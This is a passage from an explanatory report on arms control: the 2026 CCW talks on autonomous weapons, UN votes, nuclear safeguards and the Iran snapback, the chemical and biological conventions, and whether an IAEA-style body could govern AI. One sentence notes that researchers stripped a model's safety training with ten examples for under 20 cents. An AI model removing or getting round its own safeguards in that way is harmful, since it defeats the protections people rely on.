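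Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed negotiations, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. Guterres urged the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Around 100 countries supported regulation, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

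Procedural disputes took up much of the week. Russian objections over the rules forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference never held its planned review of how states were applying the convention's existing protocols. Delegates reached a compromise only after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

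The compromise depended on replacing the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoeni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations would not accept that word. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives the replacement as "develop", and the Associated Press gives it as "elaborate". Under the new mandate, the experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

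Supporters had good reason to accept this, because the experts' mandate was about to expire and without a deal the CCW talks might have ended. Opponents also had reason to keep the talks going. Russia has said that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, and the talks' collapse would have given supporters a strong case for moving to the General Assembly, where Russia could not have blocked them.

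Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" because it kept open the path to a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International saw it as two more years of delay. Nakamitsu has a point, because the experts now have to produce an instrument, whereas their previous mandate covered only its elements. But the parties will need consensus again in 2028, so any government that opposes binding rules can still block them.

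Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can have a special conference called to consider a new protocol. An objecting state could not then prevent talks, but it could probably still block the resulting protocol, because the conference is meant to adopt protocols the same way states adopted the convention, by consensus.

### The votes in the General Assembly

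The General Assembly has voted on resolutions about autonomous weapons, the same systems discussed in the CCW talks. It has also voted on broader resolutions about military AI, which include software that recommends targets or helps plan operations while people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) gives the voting results on autonomous weapons for 2023 and 2024, and the UN's records give those for 2025.

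| Date | Subject | Main request or demand | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | A report by the Secretary-General | 152–4–11 |
| December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Informal consultations in New York | 166–3–15 |
| December 2024 | Military AI | A report by the Secretary-General | 159–2–5 |
| December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | Completion of the experts' text with a view to future negotiations | 164–6–7 |
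| December 2025 | Military AI | Informal exchanges in Geneva | 167–5–5 |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command | Human control and oversight | 118–9–44 |
| October 2026 (First Committee) | Autonomous weapons | Negotiation of an instrument | 163 in favour |

The requests on autonomous weapons grew more ambitious each year without losing much support. The 2024 resolution left out a call for treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed it, according to Human Rights Watch. The committee's text of October 2026 included one, and Anews reported that the ICRC cited the text's 163 supporters when it criticised the outcome in Geneva a month later. Only about 95 to 100 states spoke up for a treaty at the review conference, partly because not all of the 163 are parties to the CCW. Some of the 163 also apparently cared less about the matter than their votes suggest.

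The United States voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on military AI in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea opposed it. In 2025 it voted against that year's resolution, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The 2025 resolution did little more than arrange at most three days of talks, so its contents are unlikely to explain the change. A new administration had taken office in January 2025, and it has also opposed a larger UN role in civilian AI.

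Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution on nuclear command: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Several of them have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they were probably not objecting to that idea. The resolution demanded human control "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and it applied to whole command and communications systems, which cover much more than the final decision to launch.

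### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

Some governments have tried to make progress through non-binding agreements. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments backed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and supported clear chains of command, testing and training.

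The United States had launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it. Most were American allies and partners, and China, Russia and India were not among them. They promised, among other things, to:

- carry out legal reviews of military AI;
- have senior officials oversee uses with serious consequences;
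- train the people who use or approve the systems, so that they understand the limits;
- test systems throughout their working lives;
- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and to switch a system off.

These are sensible engineering and management rules, and an army that followed them would probably have fewer accidents. The declaration doesn't ban any weapon or require signatories to report what they have done. The first version also included a promise of human control over nuclear decisions. The United States removed it from the revised text of November 2023, although President Biden and China's leader jointly made a similar promise a year later.

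### Treaties made without the major powers

Governments have twice negotiated a weapons treaty outside the CCW after failing to get what they wanted within it. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing states to return to Ottawa the following year to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. They negotiated it in Oslo, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and left the talks when it did not get them. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after CCW parties failed in 2006 to agree on negotiations. More than 100 states adopted the resulting treaty in Dublin in 2008.

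The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have joined neither the treaty banning antipersonnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions. But the states that did join have destroyed more than 55 million antipersonnel mines and all their declared stockpiles of cluster munitions. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but had risen above 6,000 again by 2024.

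The treaties do not bind non-members but have probably influenced some of them. The number of countries making antipersonnel mines fell from more than 50 to around a dozen. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped in 2016, blaming weak orders and the political climate. The United States hardly used antipersonnel mines after 1991, but it had already restricted exports in 1992, so the treaty was not the only reason for its restraint. That restraint was also not secure. President Obama limited the use of mines in 2014, President Trump relaxed the policy in 2020, and President Biden restored the limits in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine two years later.

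Russia has used cluster munitions and landmines extensively in Ukraine, and some of its neighbours have responded by leaving the treaties that ban them. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then withdrew from the landmine treaty, with effect between December 2025 and February 2026. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal from that treaty, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations instead, which other members disputed. The governments that left argued that they could not give up a useful defence against an enemy that had never accepted the ban.

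### Could supporters do the same for autonomous weapons?

Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to start negotiations. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a good precedent. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on that treaty in March 2013, and within a week the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise pass it by majority vote and let other states join later.

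States negotiating a treaty would also have a draft that every major military power in the CCW allowed to pass. The experts' definition would save them from repeating an argument that took years. A treaty could affect the weapons trade even if the countries with the largest armies didn't join, provided its members stopped their own companies from making certain systems or supplying parts for them. Some important producers are in countries that might join.

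Several countries that want rules are reluctant to move negotiations out of the CCW. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that separate processes could deepen divisions between states. South Korea argued for keeping the major powers involved. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey would leave out many of the leading developers and users of military drones. It might also make agreement with them harder if they treated the CCW talks as finished.

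The landmine treaty is also a less encouraging precedent than campaigners sometimes suggest. When it was signed in 1997, mines had been killing and injuring civilians for decades, often long after wars ended, and some retired generals said publicly that armies could do without them. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are becoming more valuable to armies, especially where jamming is heavy. Ukraine is unlikely to give them up during the war, and the countries that have just left the landmine treaty would be hard to persuade.

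A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have a better chance of being agreed than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Armies could still use autonomous systems against missiles, tanks and other drones, where the military case is strongest. Governments near Russia might still refuse, since infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, but they would have to give up less than under a general ban. The narrower ban would also cover the weapons that, according to Anews, the UN human rights office fears most in the hands of armed groups and criminals. A treaty could require its members to criminalise such weapons and control the sale of the software and parts, which would be useful even if no major power signed.

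## What does the record of nuclear control show?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may go ahead without the major powers. The first plan for controlling nuclear weapons needed their participation, and it failed. Governments later built a more modest system of promises and inspections, which many proposals for an international AI agency borrow from.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage every plant that could make material for a bomb. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the proposal to a new UN commission. Under the plan, governments could still run laboratories and small reactors under licence.

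Most of the scheme came from a report that a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had written for the US government that spring. The group doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material and inspectors can't tell which a government intends to make. If the authority alone could own such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation.

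Baruch added penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, because otherwise a great power secretly building a bomb could have blocked its own punishment. Acheson thought this was a mistake, since only war could force a great power to accept punishment, whatever the voting rules.

The Soviet Union had several reasons to refuse the American plan. American allies had a majority in the UN, so without the veto Moscow could expect to lose any important vote. Foreign managers would have controlled part of Soviet industry. The United States would also have kept its bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union gave up trying to build one. Moscow proposed instead that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and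 Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals would likewise object to an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. The warning is sensible, but a fairer offer might have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

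### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much less. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and every member promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

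Boudreaux and colleagues argue, in Hatz's summary, that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

Many countries complain that the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But none of the five has given up its weapons, and some are adding to them.

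### How safeguards work

A state first declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives the agency the designs of its nuclear facilities. The agency uses the designs to decide where to measure material and put cameras and seals.

The second step is accounting. Each facility records what comes in and what goes out, and regularly measures what it has. Inspectors then calculate:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

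If a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If it has only 548 kg, the missing 2 kg could be a measurement error, material stuck in the pipes, or theft.

Inspectors check the records on site. They count and weigh items, take samples, and review camera footage. Their aim is to detect in time the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, allowing for waste in manufacturing. The IAEA's standard values are:

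| Material | Significant quantity | Usual goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month if separated, three months if in spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month if unused, three months if in spent fuel |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | One year |

Critics consider some of these quantities too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Very large plants are a harder problem. At a plant that processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring as well as the accounts.

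If the inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the director general reports it to the agency's 35-country Board of Governors. The Board can find the state in non-compliance and refer it to the Security Council. In practice, a long time may pass between these two steps. In Iran's case they required separate resolutions, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Council can then demand cooperation or impose sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes the measure.

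### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. In practice, the inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared.

Inspectors discovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council forced Iraq to let them go almost anywhere. In response, the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol in 1997. It requires a participating state to provide more information and let inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice. More than 140 countries apply it, but it is voluntary.

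Inspectors did much better in Iraq the second time, but their accurate findings could not stop a major power that had decided on war. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his staff had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later, and American investigators eventually confirmed that he had been right.

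### What inspectors caught in North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation. Laboratory analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it declared. The IAEA asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

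In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred it to the Security Council, which only called on it to cooperate. China opposed sanctions. The United States negotiated a deal in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the NPT the next month, and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

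The inspectors had detected the violation from a few samples more than a decade before the test, but governments could not agree on how to respond. The treaty also allows a member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, so a state can acquire nuclear technology as a member and then withdraw.

### The Iran deal and snapback

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

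Western governments worried that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated. The negotiators' answer was "snapback", the last stage of the deal's dispute procedure:

1. A party that believes another is breaking the deal complains to a joint commission, which has 15 days to resolve the matter.
2. If it can't, foreign ministers can take another 15 days. The parties can also ask a three-member advisory board for a non-binding opinion.
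3. The commission gets a final five days to consider any such opinion.
4. If the complaining party is still dissatisfied, it can notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. The old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted.

The fifth step reverses the usual effect of the veto. Russia and China could block a new sanctions resolution, but this vote is on a resolution to continue sanctions relief, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. One dissatisfied party could therefore restore the sanctions alone. The deal contained no binding arbitration, so nobody had authority to decide whether that party's complaint was justified.

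The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. In 2020 the United States tried to invoke snapback anyway, but most Council members replied that a country that had left the deal could not use snapback.

Britain, France and Germany, which had not left the deal, triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025. Three weeks later, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, according to The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). They freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

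Russia and China deny that any of this was lawful. They argue that the sanctions ended for good when the Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia also says the Council has finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue and removed it from its agenda, Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports.

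Snapback had restored the sanctions without a vote, but it couldn't make the Council enforce them. A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations. The National, citing diplomats, reported that Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel in April 2026, and that the sanctions committee had no chair and could not work. On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate by a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Britain said the sanctions still bind every UN member. That seems the better reading of the procedure, but governments that reject it can trade with Iran as if the sanctions did not exist. France said it would study other ways to enforce them. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one some governments set up after Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

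### Inspections in Iran after the attacks

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance over its failure to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but it declared that agreement over on 20 November, according to a text that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as an IAEA report. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

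Before the first attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. This stockpile contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's yardstick if enriched further. The Straits Times reported that the agency believes over 200 kg of the stockpile remains at one site, but inspectors can't confirm it.

Iran declared a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. After a year without access, they still don't know exactly where the plant is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

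On 9 September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry said the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the original finding, which came the day before the bombing and concerned much older events. Iran has a better case on access to the bombed sites, since few governments would readily tell inspectors where their uranium was if they expected another attack. But the IAEA maintains that safeguards obligations continue regardless.

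In its next report, in November, the IAEA said inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This lack of verification is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb. Before the 2025 war, the IAEA had reported no sign of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

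The UN Security Council is unlikely to act on the IAEA board's referral of Iran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that a senior Iranian lawmaker said in late November that parliament was ready to pass a bill on leaving the NPT if the state decided to leave.

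### The failed review of May 2026

The treaty's members normally meet every five years to review it. Their conference in New York ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. They last agreed on one in 2010.

The president of the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to a decision because he saw no consensus. He said an important reason was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Geo News reported that delegates had already dropped much else to get a deal, including concern about North Korea's weapons and a call for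 the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that these conferences should not focus on regional issues, because each of the last three deadlocked over a single one. His advice might produce more agreed documents, but it would mean avoiding Iran, the treaty's most urgent case. Viet also said there were difficulties with other parts of the draft. The treaty remains in force, and its inspections do not depend on the outcome of a review.

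### Did the regime limit the spread of weapons?

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined the treaty as non-nuclear states.

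A warning that did not come true is weak evidence that the treaty worked, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Statistical comparisons are somewhat stronger evidence. In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that countries that had ratified the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after allowing for countries with little interest in them being more likely to join. Their method can't fully separate the treaty's effect from other influences on these decisions.

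Alliances are the strongest rival explanation. West Germany and Japan could have built a bomb but relied on American protection. South Korea started a secret programme in the 1970s and ratified the treaty in 1975 under pressure from Washington, which could threaten to reduce its support. A weapons programme is also expensive, and most countries have no enemy that would justify one. Deterrence could work in either direction, since a government might avoid building a bomb for fear of being attacked first or becoming a nuclear target, or might want one after seeing what happened to countries without them.

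These explanations don't exclude the treaty's influence. American pressure on South Korea was more effective because the United States could demand that it join the treaty, which was a clear commitment that inspections helped to check. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry largely for domestic reasons, but set up mutual inspections in 1991 so that each could trust the other. The regime probably had the most influence on governments that were undecided or wanted assurance about their neighbours. It did much less to stop those that were determined to have a bomb and willing to accept the consequences.

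### Could there be an IAEA for AI?

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defends the idea in more detail. The proposed agency would share the benefits of AI and monitor compliance with safeguards, and countries would have to comply to import the most advanced chips.

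#### Physical material

AI most resembles nuclear technology in the hardware used to train large models. In 2024 Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide. For many of the steps in making these chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work. Each type of sensitive nuclear equipment on the main international export control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

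Smuggled chips are harder to find than uranium because they do not give off radiation. American prosecutors say one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in under a year (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A trained model is also a file that, unlike plutonium, anyone with access can copy. Once a developer releases a model for download, others can run and modify it without a large data centre. Researchers have removed a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

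AI also has no fixed equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in twenty years as it is now, but better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Belfield accepts that his case would be much weaker if that requirement fell quickly, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

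Other defenders argue that an agency doesn't need to watch everything. A study by Baker, which Hatz reviews, concludes that verification could be about as manageable as in nuclear arms control if it focused on chips and governments prepared the methods early. Gomes wants an institution "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, with safeguards built into the hardware. Focusing on hardware is a reasonable answer for the largest future training runs, but it does little about capable models already in circulation.

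#### Private developers

The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants, because states accept the obligation and make their companies comply. The fact that private companies develop most advanced AI, whereas governments built the first bombs, is therefore a weaker objection to the nuclear comparison than it seems. Belfield thinks an AI agency could concentrate on five to ten companies.

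The IAEA's approach would be hard to apply to AI in practice because the agency works through national authorities that track nuclear material, and few governments know nearly as much about the AI models being trained on their territory. An inspector who relied on a company's declarations could also have missed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI was slow to notice.

#### Agreement on the danger

After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what an atomic bomb would do. Several works that Hatz reviews point out that there is no comparable agreement about AI. For example, governments still differ widely over the risk of losing control of AI systems.

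Defenders can reply that the nuclear regime did not begin with complete agreement either. The Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, so a shared sense of danger was not enough to secure agreement. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before the NPT, and its inspections were limited at first. Belfield expects an AI regime to grow just as gradually, perhaps over decades. But a slow start is a serious drawback when the technology is advancing so quickly.

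#### Who would accept inspection?

The nuclear bargain let countries have civilian technology without the weapons. The distinction was never perfect, but uranium for most power reactors is enriched to no more than 5%, and inspectors can measure whether it has been enriched further. But an AI model that helps a biologist design a vaccine might also help one design a pathogen. An agency that promised to share the benefits of AI would have to find a way to do so without sharing the dangerous abilities.

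The NPT also exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from most compulsory inspections. They voluntarily accept some IAEA visits to civilian sites, but the agency does not inspect their arsenals. Most of the largest AI clusters are in the United States and China, two of these five powers, so an AI agency that copied this arrangement would spend its time on countries without the most dangerous systems.

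The better precedent for inspecting those two countries is probably the series of treaties, beginning in 1987, that let the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) inspect each other's missile sites. Each had to open its own sites to see the other's. New START, the last of those treaties, expired in February 2026.

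## What do the chemical, biological, ozone and aviation agreements show?

Four other agreements deal with problems that in some ways resemble AI more than nuclear control does. Ordinary factories can make chemical weapons, and ordinary laboratories can make biological ones. Private companies made the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and others fly most of the aircraft that cross borders.

### Chemical weapons

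The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. They promise never to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any they have. The ban covers every toxic chemical unless a state has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. It therefore also covers poisons invented after the negotiators wrote it.

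The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Members declare their weapons and their relevant chemical plants, and OPCW inspectors visit the plants and watch the weapons being destroyed. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the roughly 72,000 tonnes that members had declared by then. This took much longer than planned. Libya, Russia and the United States missed an extended deadline of April 2012, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

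If one member suspects another of cheating, the convention offers a series of steps:

1. The first state asks the other to explain. The suspected state has ten days to reply.
2. The first state can ask the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members, to obtain an explanation. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the suspected state again has ten days.
3. The first state can request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in the other country. It may do this without taking the earlier steps. The suspected state can't refuse, and the Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
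4. The inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. The host can take up to 108 hours after that to let them past the site's perimeter. It may cover secret equipment or papers, but must then make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying.
5. The Council considers the inspectors' report. The conference of all members can suspend a state's rights, recommend joint measures against it, and refer grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

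A dispute over what the convention means can go to the ICJ only if both states agree.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. A suspect might move the evidence before the inspectors arrived, and it would then seem to be cleared when they found nothing. The accuser might also have to reveal its intelligence, and the suspect could demand an inspection in return. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England but did not request an inspection in Russia. In October 2021 a group of 45 states used the first step to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own. The possibility of an inspection may still deter some cheating, but probably less the longer states go without requesting one.

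Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The OPCW oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and, according to the UN, verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities. But attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. A joint OPCW-UN team held the Syrian government responsible for several of them, and in late 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate.

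The convention's members got round the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. In April 2020 its new team reported that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017, the month before the larger sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. A year later, the members suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. AP (2026) reports that no member had been punished this way before.

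The suspension did not make President Bashar al-Assad's government disclose the rest of its programme. In September 2024 the OPCW's director general still could not call Syria's declaration accurate and complete. Syria cooperated only after rebels overthrew Assad that December. Inspectors have visited many times since February 2025, according to TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention*, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. AP reports that Assad's government had admitted to 26 sites and that the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026.

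The Syrian case is fairly good evidence that an international agency can establish who broke a rule even when a permanent member of the Security Council protects the offender. It is much weaker evidence that such a finding changes the offender's behaviour.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its nearly 190 parties from making or keeping biological weapons. It has no inspectors, only a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff. Since 1987, governments have been supposed to exchange information every year about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but many do not send any.

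The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

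Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to fill this gap. The 2001 draft was about 200 pages long and provided for declarations, routine visits, investigations and a new organisation. The United States rejected it that July. It argued that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and that their visits could expose companies' secrets and American biodefence work. In December it proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the talks never resumed.

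The American objection was partly valid. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample in days, so measuring stocks, as nuclear inspectors do, would prove little. But the protocol could have been useful even if inspectors missed some stocks, because regular inspections would have made it much harder to hide a programme as large as the Soviet one, which employed tens of thousands of people.

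#### Russia's complaint of 2022

A member that suspects a breach can call a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council, which may order an investigation. Russia did both in 2022, alleging that the United States was running military biological programmes in Ukraine. The meeting in Geneva ended without agreement. A UN disarmament official told the Council in October that the UN knew of no such programmes and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

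On 2 November the Council voted on Russia's proposal for a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate. Only Russia and China supported it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia's complaint was the first of its kind in the convention's history.

The evidence for Russia's allegation was poor, and the result probably prevented a commission that would have split along political lines. But a well-founded complaint could fail too, because any permanent member can veto a complaint against itself. The convention has no technical body that could examine the facts first, so governments had little basis for judging the allegation except their view of the accuser.

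#### The talks in 2026

Members are now trying again to strengthen the convention. Their working group covers seven subjects, including verification, and is supposed to report to a review conference in 2027. At its August 2026 session, delegates made progress on a body that would report regularly on new science and technology, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They remained divided over trade in biological materials and equipment. Some states want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. After years of talks, the group had only five days of negotiation left.

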